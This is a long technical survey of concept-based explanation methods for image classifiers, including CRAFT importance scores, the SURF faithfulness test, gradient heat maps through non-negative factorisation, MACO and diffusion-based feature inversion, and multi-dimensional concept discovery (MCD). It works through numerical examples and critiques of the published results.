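CRAFT reports the importance of concepts for a whole class, but the most important concept for the class may be irrelevant to a particular misclassified image. Attribution scores each concept in each image. At the penultimate layer, this score is the product of the concept's coefficient and weight, which ICE already listed for single images. Fel, Boutin and colleagues use the scores to group images of a class that the network seems to classify for similar reasons.

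Fel, Boutin and colleagues represent each image by its list of importance scores and use UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot images with similar lists close together. Each image is a point, coloured by its most important concept. For espresso, the largest group is the coffee in the cup, and others include foam, latte art, transparent cups and the cup's handle. They call these plots strategic cluster graphs and have published them for every ImageNet class.

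They also calculate two numbers for each concept. Prevalence is how often the concept ranks first in importance, and reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where it does. For lemons, the texture of the peel ranks first in 90 per cent of the images. When a pile of round, yellow objects ranks first, the network is right only 40 per cent of the time. The graph suggests that the network mistakes an orange for a lemon because their peels have the same texture, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because it is shaped like a lemon wedge.

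Reliability measures a correlation, though, and pictures of piled fruit may be difficult for other reasons, such as containing several kinds of fruit. To find out whether the pile concept causes the errors, one would have to reduce its coefficient and see whether the predictions improve. Colouring by the top concept also hides near-ties, since an image with contributions of 3.1 and 3.0 gets the same colour as one with 3.1 and 0.

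### Making corgis important for honeycombs

Someone can mislead an analyst by manipulating importance scores without changing the network. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the labelled example images from which TCAV learns a concept. To hide the importance of stripes for zebras, they changed each pixel value in 40 striped images by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. They chose changes that pushed the images' activations towards the average for unrelated images, so the direction TCAV learned from them no longer represented stripes.

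They used a version of the TCAV score that averages the size of the derivative. At four layers of InceptionV1, the attack lowered the score of "striped" for zebras from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. The attack also worked in the opposite direction. When they pushed pictures of corgis towards the texture "honeycombed", corgis appeared to matter for recognising honeycombs. The altered stripes also worked against two networks with different architectures, except at one block of a vision transformer, so an attacker may not need access to the network under study.

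Brown and Kvinge also report that random noise lowers the scores, and conclude that such methods are brittle even without an attacker. Their figures support this mainly at one layer, where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.62. At the other three layers it fell by 0.08 or less.

Kim and colleagues had earlier tried a different attack, altering images so that the network misclassified them as zebras. TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, and the team suggested using such differences to detect attacks.

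Neither experiment involved factorised concepts. ICE and CRAFT have no labelled examples to tamper with, but they learn W from a set of images, and someone who controls those images might be able to shift W in a similar way. Even without an attack, the conclusions of TCAV, ACE and CRAFT all depend on the images used to probe the network, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points out.

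### Can a reader work out the prediction from the scores?

Researchers still use CRAFT's importance scores. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), for example, applies them to networks with some of their weights removed. It describes concepts with low scores as background or unused features, but a background concept will have a high score if the network relies heavily on the background.

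Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that setting a coefficient to zero may not remove a concept cleanly, and may produce activations unlike those from real images, to which a non-linear network can respond unpredictably. Deleting pixels to test heat maps raises the same problem. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* deals with it by regenerating the input, and compares the result with deleting the same amount of content at random. For concepts, the objection matters most at earlier layers, because a linear final layer responds as predictably to unusual activations as to ordinary ones.

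As an alternative, Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF, which tests whether the network's output can be calculated from the explanation alone. For each class, SURF multiplies each concept's strength by its importance, adds up the products and compares the sum with the real class score. They first tried it on explanations of known quality. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the final layer's own weights, and then replaced its importance scores with random numbers. ICE's measure of prediction fidelity still gave the altered explanation a perfect score, because it rebuilds the activations without using the importance scores. SURF detected the change. Good prediction fidelity therefore doesn't show that the importance scores are right.

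They then tested existing methods, using five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the categories of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and calculated class probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Explanation | Same label as the network (%) | Probability error |
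|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2 | 0.195 |
| ICE | 98.9 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 0.878 |
| Random concepts and importance | 1.3 | 0.883 |

The sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active concepts at a time, did best of the seven methods tested, but Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none is faithful. They say part of the error arises because ICE and CRAFT learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit other images badly.

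CRAFT's result probably also reflects a mismatch of units. A Sobol index is a share of variance between 0 and 1, but SURF uses it as a weight in the class score. In the first worked case, with one unit of each concept, the indices of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a score of 1 instead of 4. If every class score shrinks like this, the softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, which would explain why CRAFT usually picks the right label but has almost the same probability error as a random explanation. The test shows that a reader can't calculate the network's output from CRAFT's coefficients and indices, but it is weak evidence of whether CRAFT ranks the concepts correctly. SURF also works only at the final layer, so it can't be used to decide how to score concepts at the earlier layers, where the rankings disagree.

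## From a concept back to the image: heat maps, gradients and generated pictures

An importance score measures how much a direction in activation space matters, but it doesn't show what that direction looks like in an image. The simplest way to find out is to collect the photographs with the highest coefficients for that direction and mark the region responsible in each. Later methods calculate which pixels a coefficient depends on, or generate a new picture of the concept.

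### Enlarging the map of coefficients

Methods that factorise grid positions, such as ICE, produce a map without extra computation because every position already has a coefficient. Collins and colleagues enlarge their maps by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. With a 7 by 7 grid and an image 224 pixels wide, neighbouring grid values are 32 pixels apart. If the coefficient is 1 at one position and 0 at the next, the pixel halfway between them gets 0.5, whatever the photograph shows there. The map's smooth edge therefore comes from the interpolation, and the object's edge could lie anywhere between the two positions.

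Enlarging also assumes that each grid position describes the corresponding part of the image. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) call this a strong assumption in *FeatInv*. Marking every part of the image that can influence a position would be no better, because in a deep layer that is often most of the image. When they combined parts of two images' grids and generated a picture from the result, each part mainly affected the matching area, which supports simple enlargement. But their generator takes an enlarged grid as input, so the test already relied on the assumption.

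A different weakness of photographs with high coefficients is that they may all share several properties. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two sparse autoencoder features that respond to nearly the same images and regions, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. A highlighted photograph, like a heat map, can therefore fail to show which property a feature represents.

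### Differentiating a coefficient

CRAFT has no map to enlarge, because it pools each crop and keeps only one coefficient per concept. Fel and colleagues instead calculate how much the coefficients u would change if a pixel changed. By the chain rule,

∂u/∂x = (∂u/∂a)(∂a/∂x),

where a = g(x) is the activation. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network, supplies ∂a/∂x. The difficulty is ∂u/∂a, because u comes from non-negative least squares, which minimises ½‖a − Wu‖² over u ≥ 0.

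The pseudo-inverse looks like a shortcut. If no concept is a combination of the others, it gives the ordinary least squares solution,

u = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀa,

which is easy to differentiate. However, Fel and colleagues object that it ignores the ban on negative coefficients. For the earlier activation (5, 0, 0), it returns minus 5/12 of grass. A heat map based on this number would show which pixels affect a quantity that CRAFT never uses.

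Fel and colleagues therefore start from the conditions that the correct answer must satisfy. These involve a second number for each concept, the dual variable λᵢ. A vector u is a solution exactly when

WᵀWu − Wᵀa − λ = 0 and λᵢuᵢ = 0 for every i,

with no uᵢ or λᵢ below zero. The first equation makes λᵢ the rate at which the error rises as uᵢ increases. If a concept is present, this rate must be zero, since otherwise a slightly different amount would fit better. If the concept is absent, the rate may be positive, because adding the concept would only make the fit worse.

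The two equations can be written together as F(u, λ, a) = 0. When a changes slightly, u and λ have to change in such a way that F stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a formula,

∂(u, λ)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(u, λ))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a,

which holds as long as the inverse exists. It needs only the final solution. Differentiating through the solver would mean storing all of its iterations and working back through them.

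### When the coefficient is zero

Suppose first that wheel, (2, 1, 0), is the only concept. The equations are then 5u − (2, 1, 0)·a − λ = 0 and λu = 0. For the activation a = (3, 5, 1), the solution is u = 11/5 and λ = 0. Because u is positive, λ stays at zero when a changes slightly, so the derivative of u with respect to a is (2, 1, 0)/5. Adding one unit to the first channel therefore raises u, the amount of wheel, by 0.4.

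The activation (0, 0, 3) contains no wheel, and both u and λ are zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be used. The coefficient u has a kink at this point, because raising the first channel would increase u at a rate of 0.4, but lowering it would leave u at zero. When activations and concepts are non-negative and there is only one concept, that concept can be absent only if u and λ are both zero.

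With grass, (0, 1, 2), as a second concept, a coefficient can be firmly zero. For the activation (5, 0, 0), the solution is two units of wheel and none of grass, and the dual variable of grass is 2. A small change in the activation cannot bring this down to zero at once, so the coefficient of grass stays where it is. The pseudo-inverse gives different derivatives for both concepts:

| Concept | Coefficient (pseudo-inverse) | Derivative (pseudo-inverse) | Coefficient (non-negative) | Derivative (non-negative) |
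|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 25/12 | (5, 2, −1)/12 | 2 | (2, 1, 0)/5 |
| Grass | −5/12 | (−1, 2, 5)/12 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

A gradient-based heat map for grass is therefore blank, which is correct because the concept is absent. But the map doesn't show how the image would have to change for grass to appear.

### The solver and the heat map

The formula requires λ, which scikit-learn's NMF routine does not return, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of U, one free to take any value and one with its negative entries set to zero. Each round fits the free copy to the activations while pulling it towards the other, sets the negative entries to zero again, and adds the remaining difference between the copies to the dual variables. The same procedure handles W. The solver converges much faster when it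 starts from scikit-learn's solution. For a new image, where W is fixed, one could also calculate λ directly from the first condition, so any accurate solver would work.

Fel and colleagues state the formula for U and W together. In that form, the matrix has no inverse, because doubling a column of W and halving the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged, which gives a continuous range of solutions. Heat maps avoid this problem because they keep W fixed.

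Once the derivative is available, the coefficient can replace the class score in any gradient-based heat-map method. CRAFT's illustrations use Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient of each channel over the grid, uses these averages to weight the channels at each position, sets negative results to zero and enlarges the map. In the earlier example, the crop's two positions, (2, 1, 0) for wheel and (0, 1, 2) for grass, pool to (1, 1, 1). The derivative for wheel is (5, 2, −1)/12, and its dot products with the two positions are 1 and 0. Apart from a constant factor, these products form the Grad-CAM map at the factorised layer, which correctly places the wheel at the first position. The map thus recovers the location that CRAFT lost by pooling, but only as another coarse grid that has to be enlarged.

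Methods such as Occlusion need no derivative. They cover part of the image, solve for the coefficients again and record how they change. This avoids the assumption about grid positions, but the covered image is again an unnatural input for the network.

All these maps explain the coefficient rather than the class score. Fel and colleagues tested the maps with people but report no test of whether erasing the highlighted pixels lowers the coefficient.

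### Optimising an image towards a concept

An analyst can also start from noise and change the pixels until the network's activation resembles the concept. This is feature visualisation, and its result is a synthetic picture. For a concept w, Fel and colleagues look for the image x that maximises

(g(x)·w) × cos(g(x), w) − R(x),

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and R penalises unnatural images. The dot product alone would ignore everything else in the activation. For the wheel concept, (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 10) both have a dot product of 10, although the second has a large value in a channel that wheel doesn't use. Multiplying by the cosine leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to about 4.

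The penalty is necessary because gradient ascent without it tends to produce noise that strongly activates the network but means nothing to people. Blurring the image at each step suppresses this noise, but also removes real edges. Rotating, shifting or cropping the image during optimisation leaves only patterns that survive these changes. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that even a dozen such changes were not enough for modern networks. A third approach is to search only among images that a trained generator can produce. These look realistic, but it is impossible to tell what came from the network and what came from the generator.

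MACO produces images without a generator. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over natural images and optimises only the phases, which halves the number of values to find and prevents fine noise from building up. It also crops the image at random and adds a little noise at each step.

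Other networks recognise the intended ImageNet class more often in MACO's pictures than in those made by the older Fourier method. When Fel, Boissin and colleagues made pictures for a vision transformer called FlexiViT, six other networks recognised the class in 64 to 96 per cent of MACO's pictures, compared with 25 to 61 per cent of the Fourier ones. They also asked 174 people which of two partly covered photographs would excite a class more. People who had seen MACO's pictures for that class did better than those who had seen the older ones, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen none. Fel, Boissin and colleagues have also published MACO's pictures of CRAFT concepts for all ImageNet classes, but these tests covered only output classes, so they don't show how well MACO depicts a factorised concept.

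The pictures people see are not the ones the network responds to most strongly, because they are also made to look natural. Without the random crops and noise, the class score that MACO reached on FlexiViT rose from about 5 to almost 12, but the pictures looked less natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues acknowledge that if a network relies on an unnatural pattern, a faithful picture may have to look unnatural too. They also cite research in which real photographs helped people more than feature visualisations did, and recommend using the two together.

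Researchers still use MACO. In 2025, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* applied it to the neurons behind a prediction. But Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, find that MACO often fills the picture with repeated patterns. Instead of maximising the activation, they match its distribution to that of real images. For each channel, they sort the values from the generated image and from reference images, and reduce the differences between the two sorted lists. If a real image has the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four positions and a generated image has 3 at every position, this pushes three of the generated values towards 0 and one towards 4, which removes most of the copies of the pattern.

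VITAL can also depict CRAFT's concepts. It weights each activation by its relevance to the concept, which keeps the grass behind an animal, for example, out of the picture of an ear. The reference images for an inner feature are crops that strongly activate it, so without the weighting, anything that always appears in those crops could also appear in the picture and make it as ambiguous as the crops themselves. Görgün and colleagues report that people understood VITAL's pictures better than those of earlier methods. A picture of an inner neuron takes two to three minutes to generate.

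### Why there is no exact inverse

Feature visualisation produces only one of the many images that fit a concept. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while the last grid of ResNet-50 holds 100,352. Close to almost any image, this network behaves like a linear function, so, ignoring the rounding of pixel values, the pixels can change slightly in at least 50,176 independent directions without affecting the grid. Pooling reduces the grid to 2,048 numbers, which allows far more changes.

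*Readout Representation* (2025) defines inversion as finding the whole set of inputs whose activations come closest to a target. The word "closest" is needed because an exact match may not exist. For example, if an analyst removes half of a concept from an activation, there may be no image that produces the modified activation.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) traces the chosen activation back through the network's operations on the original image, using their local derivatives. This avoids searching for a matching image, but the result is specific to the original image and does not show which other images would produce the same activation.

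### Pictures from a diffusion model

FeatInv draws samples from the set of possible images instead. Neukirch and colleagues start with a trained diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. They leave it unchanged and add a second network that steers it with the activations from the last grid before pooling. The text prompt is always the same and names no object. Each vision network and layer needs its own version, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics processors.

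During training, the steering network learns only to help remove noise from photographs. Neukirch and colleagues then test it by feeding 10,000 generated images back into the vision network and comparing their activations with those of the original images. The table gives the median cosine similarity over grid positions and the share of images that keep the original label. The last column shows how often the network recognises images that the diffusion model made from the class name alone.

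| Network | Cosine similarity | Label kept (%) | Recognised from class name alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63 | 68 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 0.61 | 76 | 71 |
| SwinV2 (transformer) | 0.57 | 81 | 72 |

Neukirch and colleagues are generous in calling the alignment very good for the two newer networks. At a position with a similarity of 0.61, the generated image's activation leaves 63 per cent of the target's squared length unaccounted for, even after the best rescaling. At 0.40, it leaves 84 per cent. The label figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because a generic picture of the right class does almost as well. They show that the class can be recovered from the activations, since FeatInv never receives the class name. Measuring how similar the activations of two different photographs of the same class are would help show how much more detail is preserved.

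With pooled activations, the similarity falls to between 0.09 and 0.18, and no more than 23 per cent of images keep their label. FeatInv may still work for CRAFT's concepts, because each column of W has one entry per channel, so an analyst can add or remove it at every position of an unpooled grid.

### Separating the concept from the generator

To picture a concept, Neukirch and colleagues reduce it to a quarter of its strength and generate two images, one from the original grid and one from the altered grid. Both start from the same random noise. They calculate the difference at each pixel, repeat this with five different starting points and take the median. For photographs of indigo buntings, the three concepts they found in ConvNeXt appeared to be the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. (These concepts are subspaces rather than single directions,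 but the procedure is the same.)

Using the same noise removes chance differences. Neukirch and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences come solely from the altered activation, but they also depend on how the generator draws the alteration. If it has learned to draw wheels on roads, it may remove some of the road along with the wheel. A useful control would be to remove an equal amount of a random direction and see whether the picture changes in the same places.

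Comparing networks also indicates how much the generator contributes. ResNet-50 assigned the original label to 77 per cent of the images made from SwinV2's activations, but to only 63 per cent of those made from its own. Neukirch and colleagues regard such transfer as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a network can assign the original label to an image that reflects nothing particular to that network's activations.

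Altered activations may also lie outside the range that the generator has learned. Strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it, perhaps because the activations became larger than any in the training data. When Neukirch and colleagues blended the grids of two photographs, the activations of the resulting picture usually matched the blend least closely when the two photographs had equal shares. They would like a way to detect activations outside the learned range, because a diffusion model will draw a realistic image even then.

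Gu and colleagues use a decoder that turns the activations of a vision transformer directly into an image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes how to train such decoders, with losses that compare the output with the original both pixel by pixel and in how it looks to people. For a feature with coefficient u and direction w, Gu and colleagues replace a patch's activation a with

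a + (γ − 1)uw.

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The edit adds only the change to the original activation, so the residual that the autoencoder misses stays in place. It applies only to the patches where the feature is strongest. In one example, a feature seemed from photographs alone as if it might represent a bird's tail, pose or flight, but strengthening it turned the tail feathers white.

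To test whether such pictures help in general, they asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would have the higher coefficient. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network. For a network called DINOv3 on bird photographs, the results were as follows (guessing would give 50):

| Evidence shown | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs with high coefficients | 66.3 |
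| The same, plus edited pictures | 68.2 |
| Photographs with high and low coefficients | 73.0 |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8 |

Edited pictures added less than two points, while real photographs without the feature added almost seven. On ImageNet, the edited pictures made DINOv3's results slightly worse. A language model did the judging, so the test doesn't show whether people would benefit.

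Gu and colleagues also checked whether the feature itself responded to an edit as intended. Features of single patches moved in the right direction in 64.4 per cent of cases. Features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which the researchers edited through a combination of patch features, did so in 87.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the failures to limitations of both the autoencoder and the decoder. For more than a third of the patch edits, the picture is therefore not reliable evidence of what the feature means.

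## 2023: concepts as subspaces of several dimensions

Neukirch and colleagues visualised concepts found by the method introduced in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023). MCD represents each concept as a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin of activation space, such as a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. Unlike a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions lets a concept vary in kind as well as in strength. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, gives the example of "car", which includes sports cars and ambulances.

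### From single channels to subspaces

Vielhaben and colleagues arrange earlier methods by how much freedom they give a concept. The strictest methods treat each channel as a concept. PCA lets a concept combine channels but keeps all concepts at right angles to one another. TCAV, k-means and NMF allow any direction. MCD allows subspaces of any dimension, at any angle to one another.

"Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery" (MCD) doesn't require concept subspaces to be orthogonal, because nothing in training forces related concepts, such as two parts of an animal, to be so. It uses subspaces partly because a method limited to single directions may break one concept into many fragments. The paper also argues that only linear structure matters at the last hidden layer, since only pooling and a linear classifier follow it, and that a subspace is the most general linear structure. MCD doesn't reward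 concepts for being easy to understand, because doing so might make the network look more interpretable than it is.

The argument from linearity is not fully convincing. A linear classifier responds in opposite ways to a direction and its reverse, yet both belong to the same subspace. The argument also doesn't cover earlier layers, which are followed by non-linear steps. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) instead treats concepts as curved regions and compares them with MCD's subspaces in vision transformers. Its test assumes that neighbouring layers should contain the most similar concepts. The curved regions fit this assumption more consistently, while MCD and other methods matched them only for individual models.

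### Grouping activations by how they combine

Like ICE, MCD takes its activations from the positions of the network's grid. It must then group the activations that share a subspace, and distance is a poor criterion for this. For example, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 5, 5) lie on the same line through the origin, but (0, 1, 1) is much closer to (1, 0, 0), so k-means might put it in the wrong group.

MCD therefore uses a technique from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012), which groups activations by whether they can be built from one another. For each activation aᵢ, it looks for coefficients rᵢⱼ such that

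aᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼaⱼ, with rᵢᵢ = 0,

and as few of the coefficients as possible differ from zero. The condition rᵢᵢ = 0 stops an activation from simply representing itself. An activation in a plane usually needs only two others from the same plane, whereas building it from activations outside the plane would take more.

Suppose the table contains (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 5, 5). (2, 2, 0) is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and (0, 5, 5) is five times (0, 1, 1). Each activation can be written as a linear combination of others from its own plane or line.

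The method next links every pair of activations with strength |rᵢⱼ| + |rⱼᵢ|. Spectral clustering then divides the activations into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. In the example, it separates the plane from the line. The analyst can choose the number of groups or have the method estimate it from the pattern of links.

Real activations don't fit subspaces exactly, so Vielhaben and colleagues use a version that tolerates noise. They also remove activations that need unusually large coefficients (above the 75th percentile) and repeat the calculation. This step appears to discard a quarter of the activations before clustering, although they criticise ACE for its rules for discarding segments.

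PCA then finds a basis for each group, and a standard heuristic sets how many dimensions to keep. The directions orthogonal to every concept form one more subspace, the remainder, which holds whatever part of a new activation the concepts don't capture.

### Splitting the class score

An activation a is the sum of one part from each of the r concepts and a part a⊥ from the remainder:

a = a₁ + … + aᵣ + a⊥.

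As with ICE, taking the dot product with the class weights θ splits the class score, apart from the bias:

θ·a = θ·a₁ + … + θ·aᵣ + θ·a⊥.

The differences from ICE are that each concept can have several dimensions and that the remainder takes the place of the residual.

Take a layer with four channels, whose axes are e₁ to e₄. Concept 1 spans e₁ and e₂, concept 2 spans e₂ + e₃, and the remainder is e₄. For the activation (2, 3, 1, 1), only concept 2 can supply the 1 in the third channel, so it also supplies 1 in the second. Concept 1 supplies the rest. With θ = (1, 1, −1, 1), the split is as follows:

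| Subspace | Part of the activation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Concept 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Total | (2, 3, 1, 1) | 5 |

The parts have to be calculated together, because projecting the activation onto each concept separately would give (2, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), and the contributions would add up to 6 instead of 5. Puścian uses separate projections and notes that they give an exact sum only if the subspaces are orthogonal and together span the whole space.

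The split also has to be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concepts share a direction, but this is not quite enough. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all different, yet the activation (1, 1) can be split into one unit of the third direction or one unit each of the first two. For the split to be unique, no direction in one concept's subspace can be a combination of directions from the other concepts' subspaces. A few concepts in a layer with 2,048 channels will usually meet this condition, but it becomes harder to meet as the number of concepts grows.

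### Where a concept is and what it contributes

MCD produces two heat maps for each concept. The concept activation map shows the length of aₖ at each grid position, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The relevance map shows θ·aₖ, which measures how much the concept raises or lowers the class score at that position. MCD interpolates both maps to the size of the image. The average of a relevance map over the grid is the concept's contribution to the class score, and adding up the relevance maps of all the concepts and the remainder gives the heat map of Zhou and colleagues.

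In the example, concept 2 has a length of 1.41 and a relevance of zero, so it would appear on the activation map but not on the relevance map.

Vielhaben and colleagues show the activation and relevance maps for a photograph of a police van. The first concept appears to be windows and livery, the second more livery, and the others blue lights, buildings and tyres. Most of the background falls in the remainder. The first two concepts account for most of the class score, and only the remainder lowers it. Across the ten classes they studied, the activation map and the positive part of the relevance map correlated at 0.45 on average. They treat this as a sanity check, but it also shows that the two maps differ substantially.

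Puścian's results show a wider gap between a concept's presence in an image and its relevance to the classification. The network was SigLIP, which is trained on images and captions, with a linear classifier added to recognise vehicles. In a photograph of a cyclist, one concept covered the bicycle, but the concept covering the rider and the ground raised the "vehicle" score most, by 64 points. Two other concepts lowered the score by 140 and 130 points. The added classifier may have caused this pattern, so SigLIP itself may not recognise vehicles this way.

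A weakness of activation maps is that length ignores sign. In the four-channel example, the activation (0, 0, 3, 0) splits into (0, 3, 3, 0) for concept 2 and (0, −3, 0, 0) for concept 1. Concept 1 gets an activation of 3 because its part has length 3, although the only active channel is outside the concept. NMF avoids this problem by not allowing negative amounts. *Beyond Scalars* sets negative projections to zero, on the grounds that an activation pointing away from a concept does not contain it.

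Length also doesn't capture differences in direction within a concept. The activations (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) both have an activation of 3 for concept 1, but they share no active channel. For a class with θ = (1, −1, 0, 0), the first raises the class score by 3 and the second lowers it by 3. MCD illustrates a concept with the photographs where the concept's activation is highest, so it may show photographs side by side whose activations have opposite effects on the score.

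### How much of the classifier the concepts cover

Because the remainder counts as a contribution, the sum is exact however little the concepts explain. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore introduce a completeness score,

η = 1 − |θ⊥|² / |θ|²,

where θ⊥ is the part of θ that lies in the remainder. In the example, θ⊥ is (0, 0, 0, 1), so |θ⊥|² is 1, |θ|² is 4 and the completeness score is 3/4. Other researchers had measured completeness by the accuracy a network retains when it has only the concepts to work with. This version uses only the network's weights.

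The score is easy to calculate, but it doesn't use the activations. The completeness would still be 3/4 if the example's activation were (2, 3, 1, 10), although the remainder would then supply 10 of the 14 points of class score. It would also be 3/4 if the fourth channel were always zero, although the concepts would then explain every class score fully.

A high completeness score is also easy to obtain. A single concept in the direction of θ has a completeness of 1 for its class, but it shows only that activations along θ raise the class score. Even a random subspace with d of the layer's p dimensions covers d/p of |θ|² on average.

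The completeness score depends only on the space that all the concepts span together, not on how that space is divided among them. If concept 2 spans e₃ instead of e₂ + e₃, the score remains 3/4 and the total remains 5, but the contributions change from 4, 0 and 1 to 5, −1 and 1. Both explanations obey the sum rule, as would one with random subspaces, so the rule can't show that either is right.

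Vielhaben and colleagues also score each concept's importance for the whole class. They split θ the same way they split an activation, then divide the length of each part by the length of θ. In the example, θ splits into (1, 2, 0, 0), (0, −1, −1, 0) and the remainder. Concept 2 scores 0.71, although it is at right angles to θ and contributes nothing to the class score of any image. Concept 1 scores 1.12 because its part is longer than θ itself. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that when concepts aren't orthogonal, a reader needs the angles between them as well as these lengths.

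### Covering up concepts in ten classes

To compare MCD with other methods, the researchers ran a deletion test, in which they covered up concepts in photographs and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. The network was a ResNet-50 with updated training, and the photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra and police van. Each method except ACE used enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5.

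They assigned each grid position to the concept with the highest activation there. They then removed each concept's area from the photograph in turn, starting with the most relevant concept, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, because some methods produce much larger areas than others.

Only the first concept had much effect with PCA or with MCD constrained to orthogonal subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues discount these two methods because a single concept covering the whole object would cause the steepest fall but be no more informative than an ordinary heat map. Of the remaining methods, MCD with sparse subspace clustering produced a faster fall than ACE or MCD with k-means.

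Whoever runs the test must therefore judge which steep falls count. How areas are assigned may also have affected the result. A subspace with more dimensions captures more of an activation's length by chance, and PCA's first direction captures the most variance, so almost every position may be assigned to it, leaving the other directions with no area to remove. The test also checks the split of the class score only indirectly, because it removes pixels rather than subspaces.

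### Fewer concepts, but not fewer dimensions

Vielhaben and colleagues then counted the concepts needed to reach a completeness of 0.5 and measured the angles between them. The distance in the table is an average angle in radians, where 1.57 is a right angle. The last column is the product of the two averages, so it is approximate.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Distance | Dimensions in total |
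|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.19 | 212 |
| MCD, orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 | 1.57 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 0.83 | 202 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 1.57 | 147 |

They conclude that MCD's explanations are more concise, because PCA needs 30 times as many concepts. For someone who has to look at pictures of each concept, five are certainly better than 147. But PCA needs about 30 per cent fewer dimensions to cover the same share of the weights. MCD puts its dimensions into fewer groups, which makes an explanation simpler only if the 44 dimensions in each group share a meaning.

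The layer has 2,048 channels, so a random subspace of 212 dimensions would cover about a tenth of the weights. MCD's subspaces cover half, so they contain directions that matter to the classifier. This is evidence for the space as a whole, but not for its division into concepts. MCD and its orthogonal version have identical completeness, even though the researchers found that the orthogonal version had one broad concept and several that were barely active. They judged how broad the concepts were by eye, using photographs from three classes.

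The paper labels the PCA method "ICE", which can mislead because Zhang and colleagues tested PCA but recommended NMF. Vielhaben and colleagues include no NMF results in this comparison or in the test that covers up concepts. Their experiments therefore show that MCD has advantages over orthogonal directions, but not whether subspaces are better than the non-negative directions ICE normally uses.

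### The same architecture after different training

MCD can also compare networks. For the class "beach wagon", Vielhaben and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at five and calculated how much of the classifier they covered:

| Network | Completeness |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50, updated training | 0.49 |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | 0.84 |

The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. Over all ten classes, 30 concepts in the retrained network covered less of its classifier than three concepts did in the original. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the retrained network has a richer activation space. They contradict themselves on whether the original network's concepts are narrower or broader than the retrained network's, so the completeness scores are more reliable evidence.

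Even these have another possible explanation. The completeness score includes weights in directions where the activations hardly vary, and such weights have little effect on which image gets a higher class score. If the updated training left more such weights, completeness would fall without any change in the concepts. Measuring how much the remainder contributes to class scores would help decide between the two explanations.

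### Searching for relevant subspaces

MCD looks for structure in the activations and only afterwards tests whether the classifier uses it. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) had already combined the two steps in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. For each activation a, they calculate a context vector c, which describes how the rest of the network responds to a. With a linear final layer, c can be θ. At earlier layers, an attribution method distributes the class score among the channels, and dividing each channel's share by its activation gives its entry in c.

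For a subspace whose basis vectors are orthogonal and of length 1, stored as the columns of Wₖ, the relevance is

Rₖ = (Wₖᵀa)·(Wₖᵀc).

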